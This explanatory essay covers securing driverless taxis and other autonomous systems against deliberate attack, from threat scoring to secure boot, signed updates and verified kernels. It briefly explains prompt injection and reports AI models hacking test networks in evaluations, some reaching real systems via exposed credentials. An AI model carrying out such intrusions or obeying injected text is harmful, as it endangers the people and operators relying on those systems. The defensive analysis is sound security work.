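# Securing autonomous and AI-enabled systems against deliberate attack, and who should pay for it

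## What autonomous systems are and how deliberate attack differs from failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, crewless ships, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. These systems run on software, and most depend on radio links and remote services. Someone who gains control of the software, deceives the sensors or interferes with the services can change what the system does. Securing these systems requires computer security and safety engineering, but also economics and law, because defences cost money and the losses from an attack often fall on people who had no say in the defence.

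Autonomy is a matter of degree. Suchodolski's *Cybersecurity of Autonomous Systems in the Transportation Sector* (2018) separates automatic devices, which run without outside control, from autonomous ones, which use their own logic to make decisions. A tyre-pressure warning light is automatic, while an unmanned aircraft that delivers parcels is autonomous. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, draws the line at the ability to adapt to unforeseen changes. It also points out that an autonomous system has no human operator to compensate for a malfunction in real time. A driver can brake if the cruise control misbehaves, but a passenger in a driverless taxi has far fewer options.

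### The working loop of a driverless taxi

Imagine a company that runs 1,000 driverless taxis in one city. One of its cars is approaching a crossing when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

The car senses the scene through cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), while a satellite receiver supplies its position. Software merges these signals into a single picture, and a trained model labels one shape as a pedestrian and predicts where that person will be in two seconds. Planning software compares several possible paths and selects one that slows the car. The car's computers then send commands over an internal network to the brakes and steering. These steps repeat many times a second. Over the mobile network, the car also sends its position and condition to a control centre, where staff can help if it gets stuck, and receives maps and new software.

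*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of US research workshops, lists what this loop needs to work. Sensor signals and commands to the brakes and steering must arrive unaltered, and the whole cycle must finish on time. Processing power and electricity are limited, so every defensive check competes with driving for both.

Attackers can exploit an autonomous system's reliance on outside signals and on models that interpret its inputs. Jamming drowns out a signal, such as one from a navigation satellite, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. An adversarial example is an input, such as a road sign, deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. Software agents can also be attacked through their inputs. An agent reads a web page, interprets it with a language model, plans, and then takes an action such as sending a message. In prompt injection,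 an attacker places text or images where the model will read them and take them as instructions.

### Platform, subsystem and infrastructure

A defender has to know where a weakness is, because different companies can repair different parts. The platform is the whole machine, including its onboard computers, internal network and software. A subsystem is a part with one function, such as a lidar unit, the navigation unit or the model that recognises pedestrians. Infrastructure is everything outside the machine that it relies on: satellites, mobile networks, control centres, update servers and data centres.

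Other authors divide these systems differently. Suchodolski puts the vehicle in an end-user segment and most of the infrastructure in separate communications and control segments. Hamad and colleagues use five layers, from physical signals up to groups of cooperating vehicles. The coarser division is useful in practice because it roughly follows ownership, which is often what matters when deciding who should fix a flaw and who should pay for it. Specialist suppliers make many of the subsystems, the vehicle maker assembles the platform, and telecoms and cloud companies run much of the infrastructure.

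Attacks cross levels. A false message can enter through the infrastructure, take over a computer on the platform and reach the brakes. Suchodolski also notes that more communication between machines, with less human oversight, makes intrusions harder to detect and interrupt.

### Safety and security

Safety engineering deals with accidents, such as worn-out parts, programming mistakes and rain that obscures a camera's view, while security deals with people who want the machine to go wrong. Topcu and colleagues define a secure system as one that behaves as its designers intended even when under attack. In the classic statement of the difference, *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham described the task as programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The protocols they were writing about had only two to five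 messages, yet researchers kept finding flaws in them years after publication. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors.

Engineers can estimate how often random errors happen. Waymo, the US robotaxi operator, reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over that distance, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies its cars had about three, or one for every 90 million miles. At that rate, if each of the 1,000 imaginary taxis drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have one such crash roughly every two years. Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.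 But more miles will make the estimate more precise, and an insurer can price the risk.

Driving more miles can help estimate how often a vehicle will fail by accident, but not how often it will be attacked. A flaw might delay the brakes when the sensors meet one particular pattern, which by chance would occur once in ten years, probably on an empty road. Someone who knows the pattern can produce it whenever the street is full, so the rarity that made the flaw tolerable as an accident gives no protection against attack.

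Attackers also adapt to defenses. Topcu and colleagues describe an arms race in which attackers change their methods to get past each patch and have the advantage because they need only one opening. Attackers can even exploit safety features that work as intended. When a driverless taxi can no longer drive safely, it makes a safe stop, which vehicle standards call a minimal risk condition. This is a sound response to a broken sensor, but an attacker who learns how to trigger it can halt cars on a bridge at rush hour.

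Attacks also differ from random failures in how easily they can be repeated. Suppose that on any given day each of the 1,000 taxis has one chance in a thousand of breaking down, independently of the others. On average one car stops per day, and the chance that ten or more stop on the same day is about one in nine million. That calculation doesn't apply to a fleet-wide attack, meaning one that affects many machines because they share software or services. Whatever works on one taxi may work on all 1,000 with little extra effort. Real fleets are already larger than this. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put Waymo's at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027.

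Deliberate attacks and accidental failures have some things in common. Accidental faults can also spread through shared systems, and machines that depend on the same services can stop together, as robotaxis in Wuhan did in 2026. Some crimes, such as car theft, are common enough to have a measurable rate, but that rate holds only while thieves keep using the same methods and cars keep the same locks. A defender can more usefully estimate how much skill, time and money an attack would take, and who has those resources.

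### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

The best-known demonstration of this involved an ordinary car with a driver. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that false messages on a car's internal network could affect its brakes and engine. Critics answered that an attacker with physical access could simply cut a cable. The following year the same groups did the same remotely, without naming the car. Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive then controlled a Ford and a Toyota through a physical connection, and Toyota replied that it was concerned with wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. Valasek and Miller (2015) write in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that they chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee to meet that objection.

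On 21 July 2015, Wired published the result. Its reporter Andy Greenberg had volunteered to drive the Jeep on a highway while the two men took control of it from miles away (Fortune, 2015).

The attack route began in the infrastructure, with Sprint's mobile network, which connected the cars to the internet. The attack required access to that network, according to CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), a US government alert. The researchers used the network to reach the entertainment unit, a touch-screen radio made by the supplier Harman. A communications port on the radio had been left open by mistake and accepted commands without verifying who sent them.

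The radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks, including the one that carried messages to the steering and brakes. A gateway chip between the radio and the networks should have blocked access. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, explains that the chip accepted new software without verifying it, so the researchers reprogrammed it. Miller doubts that they would have gone on to the steering and brakes if the chip had checked.

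The Jeep still had some defences beyond that point. When its brake controller received contradictory commands, some genuine and some false, it switched collision prevention off. The parking assistant had a similar check. Valasek and Miller found a way round these checks, although it worked only at low speed. The checks would have coped with a faulty sensor, but they only slowed down two people who could study them.

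Miller writes that the two researchers could have attacked any of 1.4 million vehicles anywhere in the United States from a living room, as long as the vehicle was switched on. They attacked their own Jeep hundreds of times during the research, and it never sent the manufacturer an alert.

Fiat Chrysler had known of the open port since January 2014, when an outside firm tested the system, according to the chronology that the group's American company, FCA US (2015), gave the regulator. New cars got a fix from July 2014, but cars already on the road did not get one until July 2015. By then, Miller and Valasek had been reporting their own findings to the company for nine months. The discovery led to three fixes. The details of the recall come from FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) and its progress from FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

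| Fix | Level | Reach and speed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed port and stricter firewall in new cars | Platform | 2015 models, from July 2014; no help to cars already sold | FCA US did not say how it and its supplier split the cost |
| Sprint's block on the port | Infrastructure | Nationwide on 23 July 2015, one day after a trial in a single market; owners had to do nothing | FCA US did not say |
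| Recall of 1,416,376 vehicles for new radio software, by USB stick, download or dealer visit | Platform | 38 per cent of vehicles by the October 2015 report, 98.6 per cent by July 2017 | FCA US; owners paid nothing |

The radio belongs with the platform here because its flaw mattered because of its place on the internal network, although it has its own function and could also be classed as a subsystem. None of the three fixes changed the steering or brake units, the subsystems the attack finally reached.

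Sprint's block took a day, while the recall took two years, but the block stopped only long-distance attacks. It left the flaw in the car, where someone about 30 metres away could still reach it. FCA US estimated that about 3 per cent of owners, those who subscribed to the car's mobile hotspot, were still exposed in this way.

FCA US and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) disagreed about whether the cars had a defect. FCA US maintained that they did not, and pointed out that nobody had reported a real attack in up to three years of use, but NHTSA asked for a safety recall anyway. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the closing note of its investigation, covers 30 reports of suspected hacking or related theft, 26 of them from after the Wired article, and confirms none. This is limited reassurance, because by Miller's account the attack left almost no forensic evidence. And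 a clean record, which would be strong evidence that a brake pad is sound, shows little about a flaw that nobody has yet chosen to exploit.

FCA US paid for the recall, but drivers and other road users had carried the risk for eighteen months after the first test. Economists call this an external cost. Those people had no part in the decision to wait. In a driverless taxi, there would also have been no driver to intervene.

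Before anyone attacks it, the company with 1,000 taxis has to decide what counts as an adequate defence, given that no defence is perfect and the attacker will study whichever one it builds. It also has to settle who should pay for that defence: the company, the makers of the cars and their parts, the insurers, or the public whose streets the taxis use.

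## Deciding which attacks to defend against

No company can defend 1,000 taxis against every conceivable attack, so the work starts with a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they could reach. Carmakers have a standard procedure for turning that statement into priorities, called threat analysis and risk assessment. It comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a vehicle cybersecurity standard released in August 2021. UN Regulation No. 155 also makes a risk assessment of the vehicle a condition for type approval (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*).

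### The procedure in ISO/SAE 21434

The analyst first defines the item, which is the component or group of components that performs a vehicle function. The definition sets the item's boundary, outlines its architecture and records assumptions, for example that certain messages are encrypted. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from the standard, a headlamp system that dips its beam when a camera detects an approaching car.

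Next the analyst lists the assets, which are the parts and data whose confidentiality, integrity or availability needs protection. One asset here is the message that switches the lamps on and off, whose integrity must be protected. A damage scenario describes how road users could be harmed if that integrity is lost. In this case, the lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree. A threat scenario describes the cause, which here is someone forging the message.

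The analyst then rates the impact of the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy). Next, the analyst identifies the attack path, the sequence of actions that would carry out the threat. In the headlamp example, an attacker enters through a Bluetooth connection and works through a chain of onboard computers to the lamp switch.

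Each attack path gets a feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. The standard offers three example methods for this. The most detailed adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need, so a low total means an easy attack. Where several paths lead to the same threat, the threat normally gets the rating of the easiest path.

Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a severe impact with high feasibility scores 5. A severe impact with low feasibility, a major impact with medium feasibility and a moderate impact with high feasibility each score 3.

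Finally, the company decides what to do about each risk. It can avoid the risk by removing the feature that creates it, reduce it with a defence, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain (accept) it. If the company shares a risk, or retains one because of an assumption, it has to write down why, so that it can later notice if the reason no longer holds.

Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) point out in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard sets out what to do but leaves users to decide much of how to do it, which creates a lot of room for disagreement. Breier and Hou found that two of the three methods for rating feasibility give every attack that needs physical access to the vehicle a rating of very low, however weak the vehicle's defences. With the points method, they could give a single attack any of the four ratings by changing their assumptions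 about who the attacker was and how much information was already public. A risk value is therefore best read as an organised judgement that others can check and dispute.

### Three threats to the taxi fleet

The taxi company first decides what its analysis will cover. The standard defines an item by its function in the vehicle, and Marques and colleagues note that it has no requirements specific to autonomous vehicles or road infrastructure. A carmaker could therefore follow it without ever examining the control centre. So the company takes the whole service as its item: 1,000 identical cars, their shared software, the mobile link and the control centre. It records the assumptions that every car carries a map that includes the city's permanent road signs, and that control-centre staff can order any or all of the cars to make a safe stop.

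The company might face three threats. In the first, a vandal paints over a stop sign. The map still shows the sign, so the worst likely result is sudden braking or a low-speed collision, and the company rates the impact as moderate. In the second, someone uses a portable jammer against satellite navigation over a few streets. The cars can manage for a while with cameras, lidar and the map, but perhaps 20 lose track of their position and stop for an hour, which the company also rates as moderate. In the third, a criminal steals a staff member's login for the control centre and orders the entire fleet to stop at rush hour. Cars halt in tunnels and on bridges, other vehicles run into them and ambulances cannot get through, so the company rates the impact as severe.

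The table scores the three using the standard's example points, as Breier and Hou list them. The scores are illustrative, and another analyst could justify different ones.

| Factor | Points available | Defaced sign | Jammed navigation | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
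| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 1: high | 5: high | 21: low |
| Impact | | Moderate | Moderate | Severe |
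| Risk value | 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three threats score 3, although the stolen credential is by far the hardest to carry out. The defaced sign's score assumes that the sign is on the car's map. Roadworks often have temporary signs that are missing from the map, and a fatal crash would be credible if a car misread one, which would raise the score to 5. The company would want to check that assumption early.

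To break the tie, the company can compare how much service it would lose in each attack. Jamming stops 20 cars for an hour, a loss of 20 car-hours. If staff need six hours to check and release the 1,000 cars stopped by the credential attack, the company loses 6,000 car-hours, as much as in 300 jamming incidents. At one jamming incident a week, 300 would take nearly six years, so the credential attack should come first if the company thinks it could happen more than once in six years. A later section puts money values on such losses, but car-hours are enough to settle the order. They probably understate the difference, because 1,000 cars stopping at once could close the city's main roads, while other drivers could get around 20.

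The standard's impact scale misses this because its highest rating is severe, and one fatal crash is already severe. Some older methods handle it a little better. EVITA, an automotive security project that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, scores a fatal injury in one vehicle at 3 and fatal injuries in several vehicles at 4. But fatal injuries in two cars get the same score as fatal injuries in 1,000. EVITA also rates the risk higher when a driver would have little chance of avoiding the accident, and a driverless taxi has no driver to avoid it.

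Given this ranking, the company might retain the risk from defaced signs, provided the map stays accurate, and reduce the risk from jamming with better backup navigation. To reduce the risk from a stolen login, it could make logins harder to steal and limit what any one login can do. If one person can stop at most 20 cars, and a larger stop needs a second person's approval, the same theft loses 120 car-hours instead of 6,000. Removing the fleet-wide stop would avoid the risk, but the company may need that command if it discovers a dangerous fault in its own software.

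### Attackers and their resources

Vandals and hobbyists have a few hours, ordinary tools and no inside knowledge. They may want amusement or attention, or they may be protesting against the taxis. They can deface a sign or buy a jammer, but most of them could not carry out the credential attack as scored above.

Criminals have weeks or months and can buy what they lack, including stolen passwords. They usually want money, and can demand a ransom to release a fleet they have stopped. States can employ several teams of experts for years, build their own equipment and attack through a supplier. They may want information on passengers, or a way to paralyse a city's transport in a future conflict. RAND's security levels for AI models, SL1 to SL5, are based on a similar ranking of attackers.

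Attackers within each of these classes can have different motives. Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that EVITA's list of motives includes committing insurance fraud, gaining a reputation as a hacker, getting through traffic faster, damaging a manufacturer's name and carrying out mass terrorism. EVITA assumes that terrorists are not limited by resources because an organisation supports them. This seems to overestimate the resources of many such groups, but it is a cautious assumption for a defender.

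An attacker's access matters as well as their resources. Breier and Hou distinguish the vehicle's owner, a workshop, a stranger with minutes or hours at the vehicle, a remote attacker, and an analyst who buys the same part second-hand and studies it in a laboratory. The analyst is easy to overlook but very important for a fleet, because if all 1,000 taxis hold the same secret key, an analyst could extract it from any scrapped taxi and use it against the rest. The company should also consider its own staff, who already hold valid logins, and its passengers, who sit alone in the cars with no driver to see what they are doing.

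A company with 1,000 taxis can reasonably aim to stop vandals and most criminals. It probably can't keep a determined state out of everything, but it can limit how many cars one successful attack affects.

### Attacks in service and attacks in the laboratory

The three threats are supported by different kinds of evidence. Vandalism and jamming happen to machines in service. Protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Ships and aircraft near war zones regularly lose satellite navigation because of jamming.

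Credential theft is common in ordinary computer networks, and AI models can now do it too. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. None of these incidents involved a taxi control centre, but control centres also use logins and could be attacked in the same way.

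Much of the public evidence about attacks that take over a vehicle's own computers comes from researchers, as it did with the Jeep. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism that engineers had built for their own use, and only four included an attack on the encryption itself. These studies are good evidence that the attacks work, but not of how often anyone will try them, because researchers choose components they can buy and results they can publish.

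The number of known real-world attacks is only a minimum. Some attacks leave almost no trace, as Miller said of the Jeep attack, and a company that finds one has little reason to publicize it.

Surveys of specialists don't fill the gap. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, sent 5,200 emails to people connected with driverless-vehicle software and got 100 usable responses, ten of them from a pilot. They identified seven unmet needs from the answers, including effective defences against current attacks. But 59 per cent of the respondents worked at research institutes, and the result reflects what worries specialists rather than what criminals do.

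### How AI changes the ratings

Much of the stolen credential's 21 points came from the time and expertise the attack would take, and AI is reducing both. In an earlier study, the research organisation RAND gave people up to eight hours to solve hacking exercises with the help of 2025 chatbots. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder exercises. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself, solved every one of the same exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real security knowledge, and the human operator mostly dealt with processes that had frozen.

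The targets in those exercises had deliberate flaws and no defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has since set a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports how three OpenAI models performed against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its makers spent five months designing, building and securing the network. They did their own threat modelling, had experts review the design and added no deliberate vulnerabilities.

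GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models built their own tools and tested their own hypotheses about how to get in.

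Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. The network had automatic protections but no security staff watching and responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The test therefore can't show whether the models could have broken in from outside or gone unnoticed by a security team. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

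In an earlier test, however, the security firm Irregular found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The two tests used different targets, and AISI's setup error may explain part of the difference in results. Irregular also found almost no progress in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. If that pattern holds, it is still worth paying people to watch the network.

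The taxi company can now score the stolen credential again. The criminal starts with a working login, which the models in the AISI test didn't have. With an AI agent, the work inside the network might take a day instead of a month, which cuts the points for time from 4 to 0. A proficient person might manage without an expert, which cuts expertise from 6 to 3. The total falls from 21 to 14, feasibility rises from low to medium and the risk value rises from 3 to 4. If the agent can also work out the control centre's internal commands, knowledge drops from 7 to 3. That makes the total 10, the feasibility high and the risk value 5.

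This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these tests attacked a taxi control centre. The ratings for the defaced sign and the jammer don't change, because those attacks were already easy and still need someone on the street. AI makes the most difference to attacks that used to take skilled people a long time, as attacks on a whole fleet often did.

Safeguards on public models slow this down, though perhaps not for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In mid-2026, such models matched the hacking performance of the best models from four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It was unclear then whether they would match the unusually large advances of April 2026.

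Attacks have not yet risen in step with capability. Martin reported in September that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts that attackers will keep the same goals but pursue them faster and on a larger scale. For the taxi company, this means a vandal may soon be able to carry out attacks that previously required a criminal gang.

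### Common mistakes in risk assessments

A feasibility rating measures the effort an attack takes, but people easily mistake it for a frequency. Marques and colleagues come close to this mistake when they base feasibility partly on the likelihood figures in CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 types of attack. A catalogue can suggest attacks that an analyst has forgotten. But its likelihood figure for an attack is the same whether the target is a headlamp or a taxi fleet, and regardless of which routes the defender has closed.

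Attackers do respond to such changes. Breier and Hou describe a secret key that an attacker could work out by measuring a chip's power consumption or read through an open debug port. While the port is open, hardly anyone will bother with the measurements. An analyst relying on past incidents would therefore put the frequency of power-measurement attacks near zero, an estimate that would be wrong soon after the company closed the port. The company therefore has to rate the remaining paths again after every fix. The six-year figure for the stolen credential is a threshold for a judgement about attackers, and, as with the Jeep, an absence of past attacks would not settle that judgement.

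Rating machines one at a time is another mistake, and averages can hide it. If each taxi in a fleet of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of being attacked in a given year, the company would average one attacked taxi a year. That average is the same whether the attacks are independent or a single stolen credential gives access to every car, but in the second case it comes from a one-in-1,000 chance of losing all 1,000 together. Liao and colleagues found that existing testing methods also mostly examine one vehicle at a time, even where vehicles exchange information. Breier and Hou suggest asking whether each asset is shared with other machines. If it is, and the impact would be major or severe, they want test results for attacks on the hardware and would not accept a supplier's description of its defences.

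Ratings also go out of date, sometimes suddenly. Breier and Hou score one attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip its check on new software. The first person to attempt it needs months of experiments, which gives a total of 27 and a feasibility rating of very low. Once somebody publishes the method, a follower with the same type of chip needs a week or less. The total falls to 11 and the feasibility rating rises to high, although nothing in the car has changed. Breier and Hou recommend rating such attacks from the follower's position from the start, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade.

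They would also reopen an assessment when the design changes, when a different kind of attacker comes into scope or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component. Advances in AI are another reason to reopen one. After the AISI test, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. A taxi company that scored the stolen credential at 21 in 2025 and did not reassess it would still treat it as no more urgent than a painted stop sign.

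## Securing the machine's own computers and software

Once the taxi company has ranked its threats, engineers can start securing the car itself. They work from the chip upwards, because each defence depends on the ones below it. For example, a program that filters out false messages is useless if an attacker has already replaced it.

### Secure boot

The lowest layer is a hardware root of trust, a small part of a chip whose code and keys nobody can change after manufacture. When the car switches on, it runs first, calculating a hash, or short fingerprint, of the next program and using it to check the maker's digital signature. Only the holder of a private key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the check succeeds, the program starts and checks the next one in the same way, up to the driving software. Engineers call this secure boot, a check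 that the Jeep's gateway chip lacked.

Secure boot establishes who issued the software and that nobody has altered it since, but the software may still contain flaws that an attacker can exploit once it is running. Old versions with known flaws also keep their valid signatures, so the chip needs a counter that blocks versions below a set number. The root of trust can have flaws too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break a program's own implicit rules, usually without causing the crash that automated tools look for. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. That flaw now has a patch, but a flaw in the permanent part of a finished chip can last as long as the car.

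### Keeping the radio away from the brakes

Engineers put the mobile modem, Bluetooth and passenger screens on a different internal network from the brakes and steering. A gateway between the two networks lets through only a short list of messages. The separation can't be complete in a driverless taxi, because the control centre has to send destinations and order stops. But if the company never steers its cars remotely, the gateway can allow "stop at the next safe place" and block "turn the wheel 30 degrees".

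Messages on the driving network also need authentication. The sending computer uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation, so it can reject forged messages by their wrong tags and replayed ones by their old counters. On CAN, the internal network in most cars, a classic message holds only eight bytes of data. A four-byte tag uses half of them, but a forger has only about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing it. The check also takes time. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 13 centimetres in ten milliseconds, so one quick check does no harm, but a queue of checks could dangerously delay an emergency braking command.

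A valid tag doesn't help if an attacker controls the computer that sends it. Engineers therefore give each part only the permissions it needs, a rule called least privilege. Shark's connected vacuum cleaners broke this rule. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher took the digital certificate from one vacuum and used it to control a second, including the camera on models that had one. He tested only machines he had bought, but in 24 hours he saw replies of the kind linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one cloud region. The certificate was genuine, but its permissions were far too broad, and SharkNinja corrected them on its servers in July 2026. In the taxi fleet, a certificate from one car should give no control over the other 999.

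### Intrusion detection and the safe stop

Some attacks will get past these barriers, so the car also needs a way to detect them. Traffic on its internal network is very regular, which makes anomalies easier to spot. If wheel-speed messages normally arrive a hundred times a second and suddenly arrive two hundred times, there is probably a second sender.

False alarms limit how the car can respond to a suspected attack. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm in every 1,000 hours of driving, and each of the 1,000 taxis drives 16 hours a day. The fleet would have 16 false alarms a day. If each one stopped a car, the detector would cause 16 times as many stoppages as the one breakdown a day assumed earlier. The company would do better to send most alarms to the control centre and reserve automatic stops for the clearest cases, such as forged braking commands. Collecting alarms in one place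 also helps to reveal a fleet-wide attack, since 20 in the same minute could hardly be chance.

The safe stop has to work even when the main driving computer is under attack. One design uses a second, simpler computer with its own power supply, its own connection to the brakes and steering, and a basic sensor such as a radar. The main computer sends it a steady signal and an up-to-date path to a safe stopping place. If the signal ends, or the driving commands exceed fixed limits, the second computer takes over. It needs its own sensor because a compromised main computer could have sent it a path into a wall. It should also run different software, or one flaw could disable both computers. This design adds hardware to every car, and an attacker can still force a stop by crashing the main computer.

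The remote controls of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, had no such independence. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, which warned that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An attacker on the local network could also cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix for these flaws.

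### Signed updates

The company will have to update its cars' software for years, and one malicious update could reach all 1,000 cars. Uptane, a standard for vehicle software updates, splits the authority to approve updates between two servers, so that an attacker who breaks into only one cannot install malicious software on the cars.

The Image repository stores software files and signed records that describe them. People control it, and it changes fairly rarely. The Director repository decides which car installs which file. It runs automatically and consults a private database of every car and its control units, the small computers that run functions such as braking. An update to the brake software would go like this:

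1. The brake supplier signs a record of the new file's name, size and hash. The carmaker adds the file and the record to the Image repository, having authorised the supplier to sign brake software and nothing else.
2. The car's main update computer, called the Primary, sends the Director a signed list of the software on each control unit. The list can include a warning that a unit has detected an attack.
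3. The Director compares the list with its database, chooses files that work together and signs instructions for that particular car.
4. The Primary obtains the time from a secure source. It downloads the records from both repositories and checks their signatures, version numbers and expiry dates, and that both describe the same file.
5. The Primary downloads the file, checks its size and hash, and passes it to the brake controller with the records.
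6. The brake controller makes its own checks before installing the file, and reports its new version in the next list.

Each repository has four signing roles with separate keys. The Targets role signs the file descriptions. The Snapshot role signs a list of the current descriptions, which prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases. The Timestamp role signs a notice that indicates whether anything is new. The Root role signs the public keys of all four roles and can withdraw any key that is stolen.

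The Director signs instructions continually, so its keys have to be online. Staff can keep the Image repository's Root and Targets keys on a device that never connects to a network, and use it only to sign a release. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a manual for a commercial update platform, describes how the owner replaces a compromised key by signing the new one with the current root key.

| Attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What still protects the cars |
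|---|---|---|
| The mobile link | Block or delay updates | Altered files fail the checks, and old records expire |
| The Director and its keys | Order genuine files in combinations that don't work together | Cars refuse files the Image repository hasn't signed; release counters and hardware identifiers, if the maker uses them, rule out old files and files for the wrong unit |
| The Image repository and any keys stored on it | Publish false files | Cars install only what the Director also orders |
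| Both servers, but not the offline keys | Much the same as with the Director alone | The attacker can't sign new software |
| The maker's build system | Hide malicious code in a file before staff sign it | Nothing in Uptane, which leaves this out of scope |

These protections are weaker for simple control units, which check only the Director's signature and rely on the Primary for the rest. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* warns that these units have no truly secure way to cancel a stolen signing key. Makers must also choose between symmetric and asymmetric keys for the units themselves. Symmetric keys, where both ends hold the same secret, are faster, but Uptane points out that the Director then needs online access to them, which gives an attacker more to steal.

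The taxi company can limit the damage from malicious code in a properly signed file by sending each update to 20 cars first and waiting a day before sending it to the other 980. Those cars would go without the update for longer, so the company would need a faster way to send fixes for flaws that attackers are already using.

### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

Separation between programs on one computer is only as good as the software that enforces it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether mathematical proof could make that software trustworthy. It hired a red team, professional hackers who attack a system on its owner's behalf. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that in 2013 the team gained enough access to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter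 that can fly itself, to crash it or send it anywhere. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how hackers also took over a small quadcopter running conventional software. They got in through its camera, overwrote the keys protecting its radio link and flew it to their own base.

The rebuilt machines used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core program that controls what all the others can reach. seL4's developers had produced a computer-checked proof that every behaviour of the code matches a formal specification. They also proved that no component can gain authority or change data beyond what the system's access policy allows.

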